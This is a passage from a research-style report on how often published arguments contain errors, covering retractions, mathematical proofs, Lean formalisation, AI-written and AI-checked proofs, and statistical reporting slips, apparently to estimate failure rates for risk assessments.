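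Most of these notices correct small mistakes. *Correction notices in psychology* found that only 17% of corrected errors concerned hypotheses, methods, data handling or analysis, the parts of a paper that usually affect its conclusions. Another 46% concerned matters such as references, appearance and publication details. In the trial reports, six of 26 errata corrected a major error, which suggests that about 4% of the reports had needed such a correction. Those six errata took an average of 333 days to appear, compared with 175 days for those correcting minor errors.

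The 4% figure rests on very few cases, and a corrected paper may still reach the right conclusion. But the figure does show that large mistakes can pass peer review far more often than retraction rates suggest, at least in a field where other researchers reread each paper closely to combine its results with those of other papers.

### What the retraction rate can and cannot bound

*Retraction data are still useless*, a January 2026 note from the University of Regensburg, argues that retractions are almost useless as a guide to the reliability of science. Even today's retraction rate of about 0.2% is negligible, it argues, if 40% to over 80% of the remaining papers are unreliable. On those figures, journals retract at most one in 200 unreliable papers. The note adds that either closer scrutiny or worse research can cause a high retraction rate, and that the two are very hard to separate.

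Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch told The Scientist (*Rising Retraction Rates*) that journals probably need to retract more papers to remove most of the unreliable ones, but that these would still be a small proportion of the literature. Much of the disagreement with the 40% to 80% estimate may come from the word "unreliable", which can also cover false results that involve no mistake by the authors. That estimate therefore does not measure how often arguments fail.

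Retractions cannot measure the reliability of the 99.8% of papers that haven't been retracted, but they can provide a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues use the overall retraction rate as this limit, which is slightly too high in principle because it includes retractions for misconduct. Fang and colleagues found 437 retractions for error among more than 25 million articles in PubMed, or about one in 57,000.

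Even this tiny rate would change an extreme estimate. In Ord and colleagues' example of a report estimating a risk of one in a billion, replacing the one in 1,000 chance of argument failure with one in 57,000 still gives a total risk of about 18 in a billion. But this lower limit applies to the average paper, and an unusually well-checked safety report could have a lower error rate.

Retractions don't set an upper limit on the share of papers that are flawed. The 1% in Cokol and colleagues' range assumes that top journals catch one flawed paper in ten. If they catch one in 100, the same data imply that about 10% of papers should be retracted. Nath and colleagues recommended measuring the true rate the way epidemiologists measure the prevalence of an illness, by examining random samples of papers instead of waiting for someone to find errors.

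## Errors and gaps in published mathematical proofs

Errors should be easiest to measure by sampling papers in mathematics, because the whole argument is on the page and a checker needs no laboratory. But very few people read a series of papers closely enough to do this, and the figure of one error in every three papers comes from a single reader.

### One reviewer's count

George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which assesses papers that journals have already published. He was one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport tallied the errors he reported in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022). Bergman found errors in 17 of the first 51 papers and 28 of all 84, a rate of one third in both cases. In 11 of the 84 (13%), a result was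 wrong as well as its proof.

Lamport defines an error as an incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. This excludes misprints, and he also tried to leave out mistakes that were easy to correct. The count includes both false theorems and faulty proofs of true ones. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), Lamport apologised for having said in several talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. By his own figures, a third was about two and a half times too high for incorrect theorems alone.

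The evidence comes from one reader in one field, ring theory, and the classification depends on guessing what each author believed. Lamport sorted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found it somewhat reassuring that he got the same total. But the second time he could not decide about one review, and he counted that paper as error-free so that the totals would match. He also noticed that two of the 51 papers only corrected errors that Bergman had reported earlier. Without those two, the share with errors is 17 of 49, or 35%.

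The sample is also small. Even if the 84 papers were a random draw from ring theory, the 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 44% for errors of any kind and 7% to 22% for wrong results. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should differ much, but he has no data on them. Bergman may also have missed errors, so his figures, like retraction rates, include only detected errors, though errors were far more likely to be detected in his sample.

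Two of the eight wrong results in the first 51 papers came from relying on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. An author who reasons correctly from a false published theorem can reach a false conclusion. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of the theory, and rechecking one's own proof does not reveal it.

### Theorems that are false as printed

A second count comes from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 papers that the journal had published since 2020. The team spent ten months translating the main theorem of each paper, but not its proof, into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. After reviewing the translations by hand, they used AI models to compare each one with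 the paper. In seven of the 50 papers (14%), the models found that the printed theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it.

The missing assumptions are mostly trivial. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about polynomials of degree n fails when n is 2, so it should require n to be at least 3. A theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao should require its set to be non-empty. In a third paper, one side of an inequality contains the logarithm of a number that the authors allow to be 1. The logarithm is then zero, and the inequality would require a positive quantity to be at most zero. Human reviewers had already caught slips in two more papers, including a definition that read "least" where the author meant "greatest".

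None of this casts much doubt on the mathematics. When the team found a missing assumption during their own review, they asked the authors, who confirmed that adding it changed neither the intended theorem nor its correctness. Stronger evidence is that, by 2 October 2026, outside groups had submitted computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements. At least four-fifths of these theorems are therefore true, if the Lean versions express what the authors meant. Nobody has shown that any of the other ten is false. The submissions do not show that the printed proofs are correct, because the submitters could prove the theorems in other ways.

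The one-third and 14% figures measure different things. Lamport would not count a missing "nonempty", because the authors never believed that their theorem covered the empty set. Browning and colleagues did not translate proofs, so they would not count a mistake inside one. Bergman would probably have reported a paper with a carefully worded main theorem and a fatal gap in the proof, but that paper would have passed the *Annals* audit.

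It is a coincidence that the 14% is also close to the 13% of Bergman's papers with wrong results. Each of the seven *Annals* theorems contains a slip that a few extra words would correct, whereas Lamport had tried to exclude errors that were so easy to fix. The samples differ too. Browning and colleagues started with theorems that were easy to state in Lean, and included none of the 74 papers that they rated hardest to translate. A proper comparison with Bergman would require a careful audit of the proofs in the *Annals*, which neither study provides.

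### Audits by machine

Rivin tried to get around small samples by having a program examine tens of thousands of papers. The program compared each paper's argument with a proof of its own and gave a verdict on both. This produced the error rates of 3.6% to 13.6% mentioned earlier, but Rivin does not report that mathematicians systematically checked the verdicts. His figures also conflict. He gives the error rate in category theory, a highly abstract branch of algebra, as 6.1% in some places and 0% in others, and suggests explanations for the 0%. He calls 6.1% the lowest rate of any field, although his rate for geometric topology is 3.6%. The abstract mentions over 37,000 papers and the conclusion over 65,000, while the counts for the fields in his table add up to 48,996.

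There are also reasons to doubt the program's individual verdicts. It found fault with seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases it judged its own proof to be wrong too. In one objection to Euler, the program relied on the sequence 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and described the gaps between its numbers as unbounded, although they are never larger than 2.

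Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, measured how many real errors automatic proof checkers miss. They collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had posted a revision and named the faulty lemma (an intermediate result) or theorem. The papers contained 109 known errors. GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model, checked the uncorrected versions in two ways. It either read the whole paper at once or first broke the proofs into self-contained blocks and checked each one separately. The second method did better, but both still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts at each paper. Both also flagged several other passages per paper. Some of these may be genuine errors that the papers' authors never noticed, so the number of false alarms is uncertain.

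Missing flawed papers and flagging sound ones both distort comparisons between fields. Suppose a checker flags 60% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. In a field where 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed, it flags 60 of those and 90 sound papers, giving a reported error rate of 15%. In a field where 20 of 1,000 are flawed, it flags 12 of those and 98 sound papers, giving a reported rate of 11%. The reported rates are close even though the true rates, 10% and 2%, differ by a factor of five. Rivin's figures could therefore be too high in one field and too low in another, and they are a poor basis for estimating how often proofs fail.

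### How a wrong proof stays in use

*Proof errors*, a running list kept by the cryptographer Bernstein, collects published proofs in which somebody later found a mistake. He keeps it partly because Wikipedia's list consists mainly of old cases, which could suggest that the problem has gone away. His list cannot give an error rate, since it leaves out sound proofs and favours errors serious enough for someone to write about, but it does give an idea of how long an error can last.

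In a 2014 account that Bernstein quotes, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky explained that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, resembles arguments known to be correct, and comes from a trusted author. Each reason is understandable, but together they mean that the most difficult arguments by the most respected people may get the least checking, contrary to the common assumption that important work is well tested.

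Mathematicians may also use a published result without checking its proof. In 1961 Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem about limits in abstract algebra, and many people learned it and used it before Amnon Neeman gave a counterexample in 2002. A flaw in Baker's 1970 argument about functions of complex numbers lasted even longer, and later authors reused the argument to extend his result. After Julien Duval noticed the flaw, Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed in 2018 that Baker's conclusion was false and listed the other papers affected.

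More often, a failed argument leaves open whether the theorem is true, as in the following three cases from leading journals. Semyon Alesker published a theorem in the *Annals* in 1999 and withdrew it in 2007, saying that he did not know if it was true. Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann published a result in *Inventiones Mathematicae* in 1994 and conceded in 2003 that they could not prove it in full. Daniel Biss and Benson Farb published a theorem in the same journal in 2005, then retracted it four years later and asked readers to treat the question as an open problem.

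A security proof in cryptography is the kind of mathematical argument most similar to a safety assessment. It shows, under stated assumptions, that an attacker has only a tiny chance of breaking a system, which engineers then put to use. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published such a proof for OCB2, an encryption method that lets the recipient of a message detect tampering. OCB2 became an international standard, but in 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and described practical attacks on the method. An error in a 2007 proof for XCB, a method with uses in disk encryption, was not reported until 2024, when two groups independently reported it within a week of each other.

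Bernstein also mentions a survey of cryptographic proofs by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who describe a separate problem in which people think a theorem guarantees more than it does. In a risk estimate this would be a failure of the model, because the proof can be correct while the system in use differs from the one in the proof.

### Errors in the longest proof

Much depends on the classification of finite simple groups, but very few people could ever check all of it. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), an announcement by Axiom Math, a company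 that builds AI systems for mathematics.

Mathematicians declared the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups complete in 1983, but the case of quasithin groups was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in 1,221 pages. Nie, Zhang and colleagues, who have formalised other parts of the classification, mention in *FORMATHEORIA* (2026) a second omitted case that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon repaired later. Smaller mistakes are routine. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, 2022) corrects a newer version of the proof and thanks 18 readers by name for finding errors. Its first entries correct references to the wrong book.

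In October 2026 Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the entire classification into Lean in 24 days, producing about 43.1 million lines of code. Reports of the errors they found vary widely. Bernstein's list credits the company with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports 34 major logical deviations. Axiom Math's own summary describes counterexamples to one assertion in one published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which uses the structure of a subgroup to identify the family of the whole group.

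According to Huxiu, Walter published the faulty proof in 1986, and the assertion fails for the group PSL₂(49). Other proofs of the theorem remain valid, so the error never put the classification in doubt. Axiom Math nevertheless developed a different argument, based on Solomon's work from 1976, and used it in the Lean version. Of the 30 or more errors, these accounts describe a new proof only for Walter's.

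If each of the 34 deviations were in a different article, they would affect just under 7% of 500 articles. That is well below Bergman's figure of one third, but the two are hard to compare because the agents needed only one working proof of the final theorem and could easily have missed errors in arguments it did not use. The comparison still suggests that an overall result can be sound even when individual papers often contain errors, at least when many specialists have spent decades rewriting and repairing the proof.

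### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in early October 2026, and that authors had already withdrawn or corrected some of them because of errors that affected the results. Mehta's November article, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, gives the number as 719. Three withdrawals could account for the difference, but Mehta does not explain it.

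Three withdrawals among 722 would be 0.4%, but that rate may depend more on how well readers could check the proofs than on how many proofs are wrong. According to 24tv.ua, Melissa Lee wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so incomprehensible that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. Experts who give up on a manuscript will not find its errors. Lee also showed one of the most prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it a serious hallucination, but such models raise so many false alarms that this is only weak evidence of an error.

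The First Proof project is a more controlled test, though a small one. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that no leading model can solve at the time, and two or three referees assess each AI solution. The second round drew 39 solutions from four systems. Barkallah and colleagues excluded the system with the most errors and kept only the solutions on which all referees agreed, which left 16. The referees judged that 13 of these needed major revision and three were essentially flawless. Because the problems were selected for their difficulty, this 81% failure rate does not carry over to AI-written proofs in general, but it shows that a system can submit a proof that looks complete but does not prove the result. Barkallah and colleagues also gave the 16 solutions to a stronger checker, based on GPT-5.5, which found about two-thirds of the errors in a single run.

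A counterexample is stronger evidence of an error than a verdict alone. In a post quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes having two AI models write an exposition of a theory he needed for formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. A company's proving tool then reported that one of the claims was false and supplied an explicit example, which Buzzard could check himself without having to trust the tool.

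Sometimes outsiders cannot check a claimed proof because they have no access to it. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, part of one of the best-known open problems in mathematical physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Until others can read the proof, the lack of reported errors is not evidence that it is correct.

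### What formalisation removes and what it leaves

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips steps its readers will find obvious, whereas Lean needs every step. This removes the kind of error that Voevodsky described, because a computer checks every argument regardless of the author's reputation. It also helps with proofs that referees cannot fully check. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that the referees at the *Annals* could not certify the whole proof after years of review, and that Hales turned to a computer check. That effort took from 2003 to 2014. Formalisation has begun to expose errors outside mathematics as well. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη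 φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής* describes one in a much-cited physics paper from 2006.

Lean verifies the theorem as somebody typed it, so if the translator leaves out a condition or chooses the wrong definition, it will check a proof of a different theorem. Browning and colleagues made such mistakes more often than the *Annals* authors left out assumptions. Mathematicians with Lean experience had reviewed all 50 translations, but the AI audit still found errors in 11 of them (22%). The team corrected these before publishing, and nobody had reported another by the time they wrote the paper.

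Larger collections have the same problem. Browning and colleagues note that the FormalConjectures repository, which consists mostly of open problems, held 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had received 511 corrections for misformalisation, or about one for every seven statements. The share of statements that were once wrong could be lower, because one statement may need several corrections, or higher, because users have not found all the mistakes. Open problems are especially prone to undetected errors because they have no accepted proof that could reveal that a formal version is too easy or false.

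Nie and colleagues had an independent reviewer compare their Lean translations with the source texts. In one of their main sources, the translations of 11 of 14 sections failed the first review even though Lean had accepted the code. In a pilot test on ten definitions and theorems, an AI translator got six right without review, nine with feedback from a reviewer, and all ten after the reviewer's instructions had also been improved. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that review catches many translation errors that Lean cannot detect.

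A formal proof can also differ from the paper it is supposed to confirm. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the computer check does not verify the written argument.

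Some checks also begin from assumptions that nobody has checked. Axiom Math describes several of its recent results as formally verified "assuming existing literature", which means the computer took certain published theorems for granted and checked only the steps from them to the new result. If one of those theorems is false, as in the two papers Bergman relied on, the new result may be false as well.

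The last possible source of error is the checker. Lean tests each step of a proof with a small piece of code called the kernel, and Lean has had bugs like any other software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them. The checker's reliability became important in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, which no human will read. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof.

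Using several kernels follows Ord and colleagues' advice to seek independent arguments, and it has the same weakness. The kernels all check the same formal statement, so they would all accept a proof of a mistranslated one. But people have much less to check, because they need to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it, and can leave the millions of lines in between to the machine.

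### Why wrong proofs have done so little damage

Mathematics can withstand serious errors, even if a third of papers contain them, partly because a wrong proof often has a true conclusion. Bergman reported no wrong result in 17 of the 28 papers with errors, or 61%. At most that share of the errors could be repaired, because no repair can save a false result. The share may be lower, since some of the 17 papers may have had gaps that nobody could fill, as in Alesker's case. However, a paper may contain a false lemma and still reach a correct main theorem by another path, and Lamport's count does not separate minor results from major ones.

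The corrections that Barkallah and colleagues collected include both outcomes. In a paper on dynamical systems, a reader pointed out a mistake in a lemma's calculations, and the author corrected it without changing the main results. In a paper on real algebraic surfaces, the author had used one equation where two were needed, and said they no longer knew whether the main result was true. Barkallah and colleagues do not say how many of the 109 errors were of each kind, so Bergman's reviews are still the only basis for a figure.

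Important theorems also tend to have more than one proof. Lidovky.cz's *Matematici měli 59 let chybu v důležitém důkazu. Naštěstí se dala opravit* reports that in 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir was translating older mathematics for computers when he noticed that Norbert Roby had dropped a symbol in a proof on which part of modern geometry rests. The omission invalidated the proof. (The newspaper dates the proof to 1965, Bernstein to 1976.) Mathematicians found a newer proof that works, so the many results that depended on Roby's should stand. The same thing happened with Walter's proof and the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

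This protection works best for theorems that many people care about, though even among these, Roos's false theorem remained in use for four decades. A specialised result with one proof and a handful of readers has little protection, but an error in it does less harm because few other results depend on it.

A risk report is usually closer to the second kind of work. A small group writes it for one purpose, and nobody spends decades looking for other proofs of its conclusion. Yet people may act on it immediately, as engineers did with OCB2. Bergman's figures are therefore a better guide to such a report than the long-term stability of mathematics. They suggest its argument has a 13% to 33% chance of failing. The low figure counts only the papers with wrong results, and the high figure assumes that none of the other errors could be repaired. Both are more than 100 times the one in 1,000 that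 Ord and colleagues use in their example. But they come from papers with long chains of original reasoning, and a short calculation using well-known formulas should fail less often.

Bergman's reviews also contain a rough counterpart to P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In 11 of the 28 cases with an error, or 39%, a result was wrong. But 39% would be too high a value for P(X|¬A), because it covers results that were wrong in any way, and most ways in which a safety calculation can be wrong do not end in catastrophe. In Ord and colleagues' example, raising the chance of argument failure from one in 1,000 to 13% while keeping P(X|¬A) at one in 1,000 raises the total risk from about one in a million to about one in 7,700.

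## Slips in calculation, code and reported statistics

A risk report based on adequate theory and a good model can still give the wrong number because somebody misplaced a decimal point. The chance of such a slip depends on how many steps the calculation has and how often people make mistakes at each one.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a calculation has n steps, and each has a chance e of containing an error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is (1 − e)^n, so the chance of at least one error is:

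1 − (1 − e)^n

For 30 steps, this gives about 0.3% if e is one in 10,000, about 3% if e is one in 1,000, and 26% if e is one in 100. When the result is small, it is close to n × e. Ord and colleagues use one in 10,000 for a 30-step safety argument about a particle collider, but consider one in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation.

If a colleague repeats every step of a calculation and catches 90% of the errors, an initial 3% chance of error falls to about 0.3%. A second colleague who catches 90% of the remaining errors reduces it to 0.03%, but this requires the two colleagues to have different blind spots. If everyone copies the same wrong constant from a handbook, they will all get the same wrong answer.

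The formula overstates the chance that a calculation contains any error when one mistake affects several steps. An analyst who uses the same wrong conversion factor in all 30 steps has made one mistake, and the chance of that is e, not 30 times e.

The formula also leaves out errors in passing results from one step to the next. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because Lockheed Martin's control software used Imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Someone checking either program alone could have found its arithmetic correct.

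Finally, two errors can cancel. Suppose the only possible error is to reverse a sign, so that an even number of errors leaves the answer right. If a calculation has n steps and each has a probability e of error, the chance of a wrong answer is [1 − (1 − 2e)^n]/2. With 30 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, this is 2.9%, compared with a 3.0% chance of at least one error. With an error rate of 5% per step, the chance of at least one error is 79%, but the chance of a wrong answer is 48%. Cancellation therefore gives little protection to a careful analyst, who will rarely make two errors in one calculation.

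### How often people slip

Ord and colleagues' error rate draws on hospital studies of drug charts, which found errors in 1.2% to 31% of doses given, with a median of about 5%. Between 15% and 40% of these errors were in the size of the dose, which gives a rate of about 1% to 2% for dose-size errors. At that rate per step, a 30-step calculation would have a 26% to 45% chance of containing an error. Ord and colleagues assume a rate of one in 1,000 for risk analysts, which is 10 to 20 times lower than the hospital rate. The comparison is loose, because a nurse can also give the wrong dose by misreading a chart.

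Ord and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Panko, in which audits of spreadsheets in real use found an error rate of around 88%. If this is the share of spreadsheets with at least one error, the error rate per formula could still be low. In a spreadsheet of 1,000 formulas, an error rate of about 0.2% per formula would give an 88% chance of at least one error.

Published statistics allow a more direct measurement because readers can recompute many of them. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Readers can calculate the p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which papers usually print too, so the three numbers must agree.

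García-Berthou and Alcaraz (2004), in *Incongruence between test statistics and P values in medical papers*, checked results from four volumes of *Nature* and a random sample from the *British Medical Journal*. The test statistic and P value did not agree in 11.6% of the results from *Nature* and 11.1% of those from the *British Medical Journal*, mostly because of rounding and copying errors, according to Ord and colleagues.

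García-Berthou and Alcaraz also reported that the last digits of published numbers were unevenly distributed, which suggested careless rounding. Jeng (2006), in *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests*, showed that they had used a test that is invalid for numbers sorted into ten categories, and that a correct test found no significant unevenness. By then, readers had opened the original article more than 25,000 times, according to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, which also criticises Jeng's approach. The mistake did not affect the rates of 11.6% and 11.1%.

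The largest count comes from *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015), for which Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues wrote a program called statcheck that finds p-values in an article and recomputes them. It found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 articles from eight psychology journals. Of these articles, 49.6% contained at least one p-value that did not match the other reported numbers, and 12.9% contained a gross inconsistency, where the reported p-value was significant and the recomputed one was not, or the reverse. Among individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so.

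The share of articles with gross errors varies between samples. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found them in 20.5% of articles, while Nuijten and colleagues cite an earlier study of psychiatry papers that found them in 2.6%.

Statcheck makes errors too. Nuijten and colleagues ran it on 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand. It detected only about two-thirds of the results, because it skips most tables and anything in an unusual format. It flagged 7.2% of p-values as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check, but the rates of gross inconsistency were almost equal, at 1.0% and 0.9%. The gross rate is therefore more trustworthy. Statcheck does not check whether the researchers chose a suitable test or entered the right data, so it misses many errors that could make an argument fail.

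The psychology data also provide a rough test of the formula for chains of steps. The median article had 11 results. If each had a 9.7% chance of error, about 67% of such articles should contain at least one inconsistency. The actual share was 49.6%. Some of the difference arises because articles vary in length, but errors also cluster. For example, statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value cannot be exactly zero, and an author who writes this once will probably write it throughout. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an extreme case, an article whose 15 p-values were all inconsistent, perhaps because its authors had reported the wrong degrees of freedom every time.

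People also seem to check welcome results less carefully. In Nuijten and colleagues' sample, 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Researchers may also have deliberately rounded some p-values down, or journals may have been more willing to publish errors that produced a significant result. In a risk calculation, the same tendency would make someone who hopes the danger is small less likely to catch errors that understate it.

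### Mistakes in machine-learning papers

Statcheck can find only one kind of slip. Bianchi and colleagues looked for many more kinds in 2,500 machine-learning papers, randomly sampled from the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes in each paper, and a second copy removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the mistakes the program reported. The share of papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake was lowest at ICLR (23.8%), higher at NeurIPS (30.8%) and highest at TMLR (36.0%). The average at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 mistakes per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The increase also appeared when the program read only the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices do not fully explain it.

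Human checkers confirmed 83.2% of the reported mistakes they examined, but this rate may not apply to the whole survey. They examined 60 papers, all with at least one mistake that the program had marked as substantive. Only about 27% of the 2,500 papers had such a mistake, and nobody checked a sample of the rest. The program might be right more often about serious mistakes, because an obvious error is easier to recognise. If only half of its reports about the other papers were genuine, the overall rate would be about 60%, and only about 2.8 of the average 4.66 reported mistakes per paper would be genuine. The rate in the other papers could also be higher than in the sample. Some false alarms came from the software that converted papers into text, which in one case dropped a square root from a correct formula.

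The check is even less informative about the figures of 23.8% to 36.0%. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many of the 60 papers contained a substantive mistake that the human checkers confirmed, so some papers may be counted in these figures because of a false alarm. Others may be missing, since the checkers judged 24 mistakes to be substantive that the program had classified as minor. One was a false claim that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. The checkers were also the study's authors, who might judge their program more leniently than outsiders would.

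The program's 60% detection rate for planted mistakes has a similar weakness. Bianchi and colleagues planted the mistakes in copies of only five papers, all of which team members had co-written, and these cannot represent 2,500 papers. The rate also varied by kind of mistake, from 53.8% for cross-references to 66.7% for formulas.

### When one slip reverses the result

A data-processing mistake led to the retraction of five prominent papers on the structure of proteins, a case that *Science* reported in 2006 and Ord and colleagues cite. The mistake made the published structures mirror images of the real ones. A mirror image preserves every distance between atoms, so checking those distances would not have revealed the problem. The five papers were also poor checks on one another because they shared the mistake.

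Code can also work correctly for years before it fails. Ord and colleagues mention a bug that programmers found after nine years in a widely used Java search routine. It appeared only when the routine searched very large lists. Calculations about rare disasters often use extreme inputs, and a program that has worked on ordinary inputs may never have been run on extreme ones.

### A false theorem in physics

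Some slips occur in the logic that connects correct formulas. In 2006 Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem about the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the standard theory of particle physics with two Higgs doublets (pairs of fields) instead of one. The theorem gave a condition under which the model is stable, meaning its potential energy cannot fall without limit. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, found that the theorem is false.

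The potential can be written as:

V = K₀J₂ + K₀²J₄

K₀ is the overall strength of the fields and is never negative. J₂ and J₄ depend only on the direction of the fields, which is described by three numbers, k₁, k₂ and k₃, whose squares add up to at most 1. The physicists claimed that the model is stable whenever, for every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative.

This condition gives V a minimum value in each direction, which is −J₂²/(4J₄) when J₂ is negative. But stability requires a single lower limit for all directions, and these minimum values may become arbitrarily low as the direction changes.

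Tooby-Smith's counterexample has J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only if k₁ = 1, which forces k₂ to be zero as well, so the condition holds. But on the side of that point where k₂ is negative, the lowest value of V is about −100 in a direction 0.1 radians away and about −10,000 at 0.01 radians. It keeps falling as the angle shrinks, so the model is unstable.

The error probably did little practical damage. Tooby-Smith explains that it affects only cases on the boundary between stable and unstable, and that many physicists use only the J₄ part of the potential, for which the paper's conclusions still hold. The journal published a *Correction* (2026) in July, 20 years after the original.

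The way Tooby-Smith chose the paper is more worrying than the error itself. He picked a standard reference that he expected to be easy to formalise and unlikely to contain a mistake, and it was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalise. He concludes that there may be many such errors in the literature. One case cannot establish a rate. Tooby-Smith believed it was the first serious error that formalisation had exposed in a physics paper, but Paulson (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, had already described one in a quantum games paper with nearly a thousand citations.

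### How many slips change a conclusion

Most slips in these studies do not affect the conclusion. In Nuijten and colleagues' data, 3,581 of 24,961 inconsistent p-values, or one in seven, changed between significant and non-significant when recalculated. In García-Berthou and Alcaraz's much smaller sample, about one in 30 did. Bianchi and colleagues' checkers classified a third of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, but they used a broad definition and a sample selected for serious mistakes. The program proposed a right correction for 157 of 240 confirmed mistakes, which suggests that most were confined to one place.

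If one slip in seven matters, the 3% chance of a slip in a 30-step calculation becomes a 0.4% chance of a slip that matters. But the one-in-seven share may not apply to risk estimates. A p-value of 0.001 can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be significant, whereas a tenfold error in one factor of a risk calculation changes the final probability tenfold. On the other hand, statcheck cannot distinguish a paper's main result from a side test, so even a gross inconsistency may leave the paper's conclusion intact.

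Measuring the share properly would require a random sample. Bernstein (2025) makes this argument about a related problem, errors in the analysis of algorithms, in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*. He finds only weak evidence that such errors are common, and equally weak evidence that they are rare, because both sides generalise from examples. He proposes to specify a pool of analyses in advance and determine a range that contains its true error rate.

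For risk calculations, researchers could draw reports at random and have two teams independently redo each one from the original inputs. Before starting, they would decide how large a change in the final probability counts as a changed conclusion. They could use the overlap between the teams' findings to estimate how many errors both had missed. If one team found 40 errors and the other found 30, including 20 of the same ones, the second team would have caught half of the errors the first team found. The 30 errors it found would therefore be about half of the total, which suggests 60 errors, ten of which neither team found. This estimate would be too low if both teams tended to overlook the same kinds of error.

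Such a study would have to be large. If the teams redid 100 calculations and no conclusion changed, the true rate of changed conclusions could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need to redo about 3,000 calculations and find no changed conclusions.

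## How often published findings fail when repeated

Nobody has redone a large random sample of risk calculations, but researchers have repeated hundreds of studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Some rerun the original analysis on the original data, which reveals mistakes in code and reporting. Others reanalyse the data using different but equally reasonable methods, or replicate the study with new data.

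SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, did all three. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026) and drew on nearly 3,900 articles published from 2009 to 2018 (Karolinska Institutet, *Half of social science results cannot be replicated*, 2026).

### Rerunning the same data

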